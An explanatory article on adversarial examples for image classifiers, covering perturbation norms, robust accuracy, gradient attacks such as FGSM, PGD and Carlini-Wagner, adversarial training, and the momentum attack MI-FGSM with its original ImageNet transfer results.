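# Adversarial examples and momentum-based attacks as tests of robustness claims in computer vision

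## Adversarial examples and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed. The best-studied cases are images. In an early demonstration, a neural network labelled ordinary photographs as ostriches after changes that a person could hardly see. Researchers who claim that an image classifier resists such alterations usually support the claim by attacking the classifier themselves, with methods that follow the gradient of its loss. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) added momentum to these methods in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, and their attack became one of the best-known of this kind.

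Defending against real adversaries is only one reason to run such tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions adversaries such as malware writers who want a malicious file to pass as harmless, but also points out that an attack is a good way to look for rare faults. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas an attack searches for it directly. People also cope far better than machines with slightly altered images, so the size of that gap is one measure of how much machine vision still has to improve.

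### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier is a function. Its input is an image written as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so its list has 3,072 numbers. The classifier outputs a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

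To turn the logits z into probabilities p, the classifier applies the softmax function:

p(k) = exp z(k) / (sum of exp z(j) over all classes j)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is −log p(y), where y is the true class, so it is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the true class. Here it is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

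Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 picture that gradient is again a list of 3,072 numbers, and each is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one pixel value went up a little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as follows:

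∇loss = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + (sum of p(k) ∇z(k) over the wrong classes k)

A small step in this direction therefore tends to lower the true class's score and raise the scores of other classes, especially those to which the classifier already assigns higher probability.

### Definition and discovery

Take an image x with true label y, which the classifier gets right. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x if it meets three conditions:

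- x′ lies within a distance ε of x, in some stated measure of distance;
- every value of x′ lies between 0 and 1, so that x′ is a valid image;
- the class with the highest logit at x′ is not y.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The definition also assumes that a person would still label x′ as y, which no formula checks. Researchers try to ensure this by keeping ε small. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers use a looser definition, which does not require the classifier to label x correctly.

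Two groups described such inputs in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did so in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented in 2013. They came to the problem from computer security, where spammers had long reworded messages to get past filters. They used gradient descent to alter a malicious input so that a classifier scored it as less malicious, while keeping it within a set distance of the original. They illustrated the attack on a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by a flat boundary) trained to tell a handwritten 3 from a handwritten 7. After the attack, it classified a 3 as a 7, though the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. They also tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past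 a linear support vector machine.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files, the attack succeeded, which showed that the networks were less secure than the first result suggested.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label l to x + r. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with a standard optimisation routine (box-constrained L-BFGS), and searched for the smallest weight c at which the network still gave the label l. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and their examples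 include the images misclassified as ostriches.

Small adversarial changes can reduce accuracy more than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the handwritten digits of MNIST, which left them hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. *Intriguing properties* also reports adversarial examples for linear classifiers, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses in arguing that the problem is not specific to deep networks. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples. This is fair for deep image classifiers, but attacks on learned classifiers are older, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial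 Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out with the example of a spam filter.

### Norms and budgets

The distance between x and x′ is usually a norm of their difference. Suppose an image has only four pixel values, and an attacker changes them by 3/255, −4/255, 0 and 0. (The denominator is 255 because pixel values are usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255.) The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, here 4/255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, here 5/255. If the attacker instead changes all four values by 4/255, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 4/255 but the ℓ2 norm grows to 8/255. The literature also uses the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm, which is the number of values changed. For the first set of changes, these are 7/255 and 2.

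The norms differ much more on a real image. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. A change of 0.5 to a single value has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, but its ℓ∞ norm is also 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255. So an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each allow some changes that the other forbids.

A few budgets have become customary. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs whose standard version has a thousand classes, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. Studies of attacks that transfer between models often use larger budgets. Dong and colleagues, for example, used 16/255 on ImageNet, about 6% of the full range of a pixel value. An attack that succeeds at 16/255 is not evidence against a claim of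 robustness at 4/255.

Croce and colleagues say that the thresholds come from earlier literature and are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reasons for the exact values. The two statements are compatible, because changes of 7/255 and 8/255 may well both be small enough to preserve the label, which leaves no reason to choose one over the other.

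### What the attacker wants and knows

The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without it no experiment could contradict the robustness claim. An attack must also keep to the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an attack in ℓ∞ may reveal something useful about the defence but does not refute the claim.

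An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve, but they can also be used to search for any misclassification. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) steer some runs towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn and count any misclassification as a success.

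In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the weights and gradients of the target model. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access and instead computes the altered images on a surrogate model, then tries them on the target. Biggio and colleagues tested a transfer attack with PDF files. An attacker who trained a surrogate on 100 files, labelled by the target classifier, did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that 5.9% of the images altered to fool one network also fooled another of the same design. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the share rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

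Researchers disagree somewhat about which attacker matters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) concentrates on transfer attacks, on the grounds that companies keep the parameters of most deployed models secret and can limit the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues follow the rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Their assumption is the better starting point for testing a robustness claim, because a model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands every transfer attack within it, but the converse is not true.

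The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies. It depends on the target as well as the attack. Dong and colleagues used an iterative gradient method to alter images on the network Inception v3, which then misclassified all of them, while a related network, Inception v4, misclassified 22.8%. The rate also depends on which images are counted. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack turns 30 of those 90 into errors, the success rate is 40% over all 100 images and 33% over the 90. Akhtar and Mian define a third quantity, the fooling rate, as the share of images whose predicted label changes at all.

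### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. For a norm and a budget ε, an image x with label y counts towards it only if

the classifier answers y at x + δ, for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ a valid image.

The unaltered image is among the cases (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on unaltered images, usually called clean accuracy. The definition requires a correct prediction for all allowed changes, which are too many to try one by one. If every value of a CIFAR-10 picture may change by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, there are 17 possibilities per value and about 10^3780 possible pictures. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected.

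An attack is a search for one bad δ. If it succeeds, that image is settled and does not count. If it fails, either no bad δ exists or the search missed it. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. (A certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the answer, gives a bound from the other side.)

### "This model is 60% robust at 8/255"

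Read strictly, the sentence means that on 60% of some set of test images, the model gives the right answer for every change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. The sentence omits the norm, which is almost always ℓ∞ for a budget of that form. If the figure comes from attacks, the researchers observed only that their attacks found no adversarial example for 60% of the images. The result would be respectable by the standards of the field. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at this budget, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best of 75.28%.

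The other 40% of the images include some that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Clean accuracy averages 87.49% across those 98 models, so they misclassify about 12 or 13 images in a hundred without an attack and another 34 only under attack. Bunzel complains that papers rarely mention how well an ordinary network of the same design would do. The robust models trail their ordinary counterparts by 7.59 points on average, although for more than half of them the comparison uses a closely related design because no figure for the exact one was available.

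The sentence also doesn't cover other norms. In *Auto-ART* (2026), ten models from RobustBench lost 12.3 points on average when the test covered several norms instead of ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points on average when only the worst norm counted. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all three of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Its best model on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, reached 28.40% under ℓ1 attacks but only 18.23% on the union. The size of such drops depends on the budget in each norm, and there is no agreed rule for which ℓ1 budget corresponds to 8/255 in ℓ∞. It is not very surprising that accuracy drops, since the models on the leaderboard were mostly trained against one norm.

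Other budgets can change even the order of the models. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks, which differed in how they had been trained, at three ℓ∞ budgets. In terms of accuracy under attack, their results were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
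| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last among the four robust methods at 8/255. These networks had only two convolutional layers, but rankings of larger networks also change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at varying ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Like Risse and colleagues, they recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε. In ℓ∞ they found only one pair of models whose curves crossed above the customary budget, so a ranking at 8/255 is probably a fair guide to somewhat larger ℓ∞ changes and a poorer guide to other changes.

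A robustness score also depends on the test images. A score of 60% on 1,000 images, the number Scionis and colleagues use for each model, has a sampling error of about three points either way and applies to pictures drawn from the same source as the test set. It does not cover rotations or colour shifts, which can be large in any of these norms and still leave the label obvious to a person. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. A user also cannot tell from the score whether a particular new photograph belongs with the 60% or the 40%.

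## Attacks that follow the gradient

The gradient shows how the loss responds to each pixel value, but not how best to use the perturbation budget. The simplest rule is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Later attacks take many smaller steps, or follow the gradient of something other than the usual loss.

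### One step: FGSM

Write L(x) for the loss at image x, with the true label held fixed, and g for its gradient. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g(1)δ(1) + g(2)δ(2) + … + g(n)δ(n)

FGSM treats this linear approximation as exact. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δ(i) may lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The best choice is ε where g(i) is positive and −ε where it is negative. Together these choices give

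δ = ε · sign(g)

which raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The attacker then clips any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1. A pixel value that barely affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it strongly, because in ℓ∞ a change to one value uses up nothing that another could have used.

Under an ℓ2 limit the changes do share a budget, and the best step runs along the gradient itself: δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. Dong and colleagues call this version the fast gradient method. If the gradient for a four-value image is (3, −4, 0, 0), FGSM with a budget of 4/255 changes the first two values by 4/255 and −4/255. The ℓ2 version with a budget of 5/255 changes them by 3/255 and −4/255.

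A linear model shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose that a classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures computes a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results, and that the weights have a mean size of 0.01. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight shifts the score by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

although no pixel value has changed by more than about 3% of its range, which is hard to see. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel value goes up or down at random, the typical shift is only about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Training on random noise accordingly gives little protection: Goodfellow and colleagues tried two kinds on handwritten digits, and the resulting networks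 still misclassified 86% and 90% of FGSM images.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM produces exactly the most damaging change that the ℓ∞ limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell a 3 from a 7, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same attack caused an error rate of 89.4% in a neural network. They took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

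*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of these regions, and more than a line in a random direction does. This rules out exact linearity, but the attack can work as long as the loss keeps rising along the step, and neighbouring regions may have similar slopes. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the logit of the wrong class rose almost steadily along the line from an image to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. However, their adversarial examples lay very close to the original images, and the linear approximation gets worse with distance.

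### Many steps: I-FGSM and PGD

Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel value, and changing that value by k/255 changes the loss by 6k − k². The slope at the start is +6, so FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves directly to k = 8. This changes the loss by 48 − 64 = −16, so the attack makes the model more confident in the right answer. The loss is highest at k = 3, where it is 9 above its starting value.

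Real networks show a similar effect. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against the network Inception v3. Even the smallest budget, 2/255, cut accuracy by half. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until the budget reached 32/255 and approached zero only near 128/255, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. If the loss were linear, each increase in the budget should have produced more errors.

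Their remedy was to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each one. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which they called the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves each value back to within ε of its original and into the range from 0 to 1. In the one-pixel example, steps of 1/255 reach the maximum at k = 3 and stop there because the slope is zero. Steps of 2/255 alternate forever between k = 2 and k = 4, where the gain is 8. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1/255 and took ten of them for a budget of 8/255. Dong and colleagues set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so that the image could not leave the allowed set. On Inception v3, their version of I-FGSM succeeded on every image, while FGSM succeeded on 72.3%.

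The finer changes made by I-FGSM are also more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images and photographed them with a phone. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that FGSM images withstood this treatment and iterative ones did not. The advantage of I-FGSM therefore applies to an attacker who can feed exact pixel values to the model, as is usual in a robustness test.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack of this type. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

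1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result onto the allowed set, that is, replace it with the nearest allowed image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the model still answers correctly, restart from another random point.

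In ℓ∞, the projection is the same clipping that I-FGSM uses. In ℓ2, it shortens any change longer than the budget, so with a budget of 5/255, a change of (6/255, 8/255) becomes (3/255, 4/255). The attack uses a random start and restarts because the loss can have many peaks, and starting from the original image every time would lead to the same one. The image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds.

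Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but the loss was very similar at each. They conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses slopes but not curvature, would find much higher peaks, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist.

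Their own results show that the amount of searching still matters. The following figures are for a network that they had trained to resist PGD on handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) summarises the argument for universality as indicating that PGD reliably approximates the worst case for first-order attacks. This overstates the reliability of PGD with a few steps and a single run.

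In a broader comparison, most of the gain came from taking many steps instead of one. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks and scored each by how close it came, over all budgets, to the best result any of them found. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9%, the best implementation of I-FGSM 94.6% and the best attack overall 97.6%. No attack that ranked first in its category used a fixed step size. Croce and Hein also attribute some of PGD's failures to the fixed step size. They note that the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so using many steps does not by itself make a test strong.

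### What the attack should maximise

The attacks so far increase the cross-entropy loss, but the attacker wants a wrong answer, and a higher loss does not always produce one. Wiyatno and colleagues justify maximising the loss by arguing that a misclassified image has by definition a higher loss than a correctly classified one. That is true for two classes but not for three. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one. Logits of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 give a correct prediction with a loss of 1.03, while logits of 0, 0.1 and −5 give a wrong prediction with a loss of 0.75. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would rank the first point above the second, even though only the second is misclassified.

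Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for an objective closer to the decision itself. For an untargeted attack, it takes this form:

CW(x, y) = (highest logit of any wrong class) − (logit of the true class)

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the example above, it is −0.1 at the first point and +0.1 at the second.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives in a targeted attack on handwritten digits, which looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that produced a chosen wrong answer. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit difference and cross-entropy both always succeeded, but cross-entropy's mean change was 4.35, about a quarter larger than the logit difference's 3.47. Three objectives based on probabilities instead of logits succeeded only about half the time. They nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which fits the sizes of the changes better than the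 success rates.

They trace the difference to the softmax function. Their attack minimises the size of the change plus c times the objective, where c is a constant. Logits vary roughly linearly on the way to an adversarial example, so one value of c can keep the two terms in balance, but probabilities vary exponentially. The gradient of one objective based on probabilities averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to get the search moving was therefore soon far too large, and the size of the change stopped having much effect on the search. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends objectives on logits for this reason. The cross-entropy gradient can even vanish, which can make a defence appear robust when it is not.

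Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner objective in PGD doesn't always make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner objective, slightly more than the 45.8% it kept after 20 steps with cross-entropy. But when Croce and Hein made the same replacement in PGD with momentum, average accuracy under attack across 43 models fell from 54.84% to 50.42%. Both versions use only gradients, so PGD on cross-entropy isn't universal in the sense of always being the strongest gradient-based attack. A careful tester would run both and count an image as robust only if it withstands both.

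### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

In fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, the attacker sets ε and tries to do as much damage as possible within it. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues used this kind of attack to discover adversarial examples for neural networks.

For a linear classifier with two classes the smallest change has a simple formula. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b and its sign decides the class, the nearest point on the boundary in ℓ2 is at

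δ = −f(x) · w/‖w‖₂²

and its distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a score of 0.5, the distance is about 0.90 in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ it is |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here about 4/255. *DeepFool* (2015) applies the ℓ2 formula repeatedly to neural networks. At each step the attack replaces the network with its linear approximation, works out which class boundary is nearest, moves there, and starts again from the new point until the label changes.

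Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower and more thorough. It minimises the same kind of weighted sum as Szegedy and colleagues did, and also searches for the best weight c, but it replaces the loss with the logit difference. It keeps pixel values valid without clipping by expressing each one through tanh, a function with bounded output. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and allowed up to 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 in total, compared with one step for FGSM. The changes the attack finds can be so small that rounding pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 undoes some of them, so Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. In an extreme case on ImageNet, the attack succeeded by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

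Testers usually measure fixed-budget attacks by their success rate at one budget, and minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median size of the change. The smallest changes give more information, because one run yields the whole curve of accuracy against ε. Suppose that an attack finds smallest ℓ∞ changes of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 (out of 255) for five images. Accuracy under this attack is then 60% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, and the median is 6/255, the smallest budget at which at least half of the attacks succeed. A tester can also turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by repeating it at different budgets to find the smallest that succeeds. Cinà and colleagues did this, and the converted attacks took the top places in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. For a claim about one stated budget, a fixed-budget attack is the more direct test.

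### Adversarial training

Defenders use these attacks too. In adversarial training, the model learns from adversarial examples that the trainer generates along the way. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem, where θ stands for the model's weights:

minimise over θ the average over images of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, implies that this reduces the maximum even though the worst δ changes with the weights, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but in the experiments the loss on attacked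 images fell steadily.

If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can produce a high loss. Training for this makes the task harder. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Very small networks trained against PGD learned only to give the same answer for every image. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier research on CIFAR-10 found that robustness grows with model size and the amount of training data but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

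Attack strength matters to the defender because adversarial training uses the loss that the attack reaches, not the true inner maximum. This loss can be low because no harmful change exists or because the attack fails to find one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that either case can be an optimal solution when training against a single-step attack. They found that an Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet had become harder to attack in one step without becoming correspondingly robust. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but on the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. The directions of the two attacks were also less similar on the trained network, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13.

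In the first adversarial training with FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, and the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD, and FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train against.

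Single-step training remains attractive because it takes little computation. *Fast is better than free* (2020) made it work by starting FGSM from a random point, but also reported that accuracy against PGD can suddenly drop to zero during training, which it calls catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of the random start to smaller perturbations on average, for which the linear approximation is more accurate, and shows that the collapse returns when larger perturbations are allowed. In one of its comparisons, FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0% accuracy under attack, and ten-step PGD training ended at about 50%.

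Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked such a collapse closely. In one pass through the training data, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. In a repeat run with weights saved more often, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, so the metrics normally monitored in training gave no warning. Weak iterative attacks didn't reveal the problem either, as robust accuracy was 86% against three-step PGD when ten-step PGD broke the model.

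With precautions, single-step training now comes close to PGD training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with over twenty methods and tested the results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Some of their results were:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| Best single-step method (NuAT) | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
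| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, these methods surpass PGD training only when it is done without weight averaging (keeping a running average of the weights during training). Pan's own single-step method reaches 50.45%. It relies on regular tests with ten-step PGD to detect drops in robustness, and resets the weights to their running average whenever one occurs.

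## Adding momentum to the attack

I-FGSM uses each gradient for only one step. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which Dong and colleagues introduced, keeps a running sum of the gradients and steps along the sign of that sum. The two attacks succeed about equally often on the model that supplies the gradients, but MI-FGSM succeeds roughly twice as often as I-FGSM on a different model.

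### The update rule

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ. The attack starts from the original image with an empty sum (g₀ = 0) and a step size of α = ε/T, and repeats the following T times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, ∇L(xₜ).
2. Multiply the stored sum by μ and add the new gradient, divided by its ℓ1 norm: gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁.
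3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sum's sign: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

With this step size, the attacker only has to clip pixel values to the valid range. The attack uses the usual cross-entropy loss and no random start.

A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the sum. If μ = 0, only the current gradient counts and the attack is I-FGSM. If μ = 1, all gradients so far have equal weight. Between these values, older gradients count less, so at μ = 0.5 a gradient from three steps ago counts an eighth as much as the current one.

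I-FGSM uses only the signs of each gradient, so the gradient's scale doesn't affect it. Scale matters once momentum adds gradients together, and Dong and colleagues noticed that it varied between iterations. One reason is that the cross-entropy gradient's weights on the wrong classes add up to 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives the true class. This total is 0.001 when p(y) is 0.999, and 0.99 once the attack has pushed p(y) down to 0.01. Without normalisation, one late gradient could outweigh an early one nearly a thousandfold. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm makes its absolute values add up to 1. Dong and colleagues say that any other norm would also work.

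In this example, an image has two pixel values, and each attack has a budget of 8 (out of 255) and takes four steps of size 2. For simplicity, both attacks use the same four gradients, although in practice each gradient depends on how the earlier steps changed the image.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM reaches | Sum with μ = 1 | MI-FGSM reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (2, 2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (2, 2) |
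| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | (4, 0) | (1.5, 0.3) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | (6, 2) | (2.3, 0.5) | (6, 6) |
| 4 | (0.9, −0.1) | (8, 0) | (3.2, 0.4) | (8, 8) |

The gradient for the second pixel value keeps changing sign, so I-FGSM moves that value back and forth and leaves it where it began. The four gradients average slightly above zero, and MI-FGSM moves the value to its limit. A decay factor of 0.5 gives the same result as 1, but 0.2 is too small to prevent the reversals.

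The idea goes back to the heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak published in 1964 to speed up gradient descent. Written for an attacker, who wants to increase the loss, it is

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + α∇L(xₜ), xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

where v is a velocity, like that of a rolling ball. Gradients that agree add up, so the steps get longer, and gradients that alternate cancel out. The ball can also roll through small dips and humps that would stop ordinary gradient descent. MI-FGSM keeps the cancellation but not the acceleration. In the last step of the example, the sums are 3.2 and 0.4, yet both pixel values move by 2. Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, show that MI-FGSM is a heavy-ball method in which every pixel value has its own step size, inversely proportional to the size of its sum. They point out that the known guarantees for the heavy-ball method therefore don't carry over, even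 for loss functions much simpler than a neural network's.

### The original experiments

Dong and colleagues worked with seven ImageNet classifiers. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The other three came from the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, in which the network also learns from images attacked on other networks. The test set consisted of 1,000 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly, so every error under attack was due to the attack. The budget was 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative attacks and μ = 1. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

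| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

I-FGSM is more effective than FGSM on the surrogate but less effective on every other model. Researchers already knew this pattern, which Wiyatno and colleagues summarize as stronger attacks typically transferring less well. MI-FGSM is an exception because it matches I-FGSM on the surrogate and transfers better than either attack.

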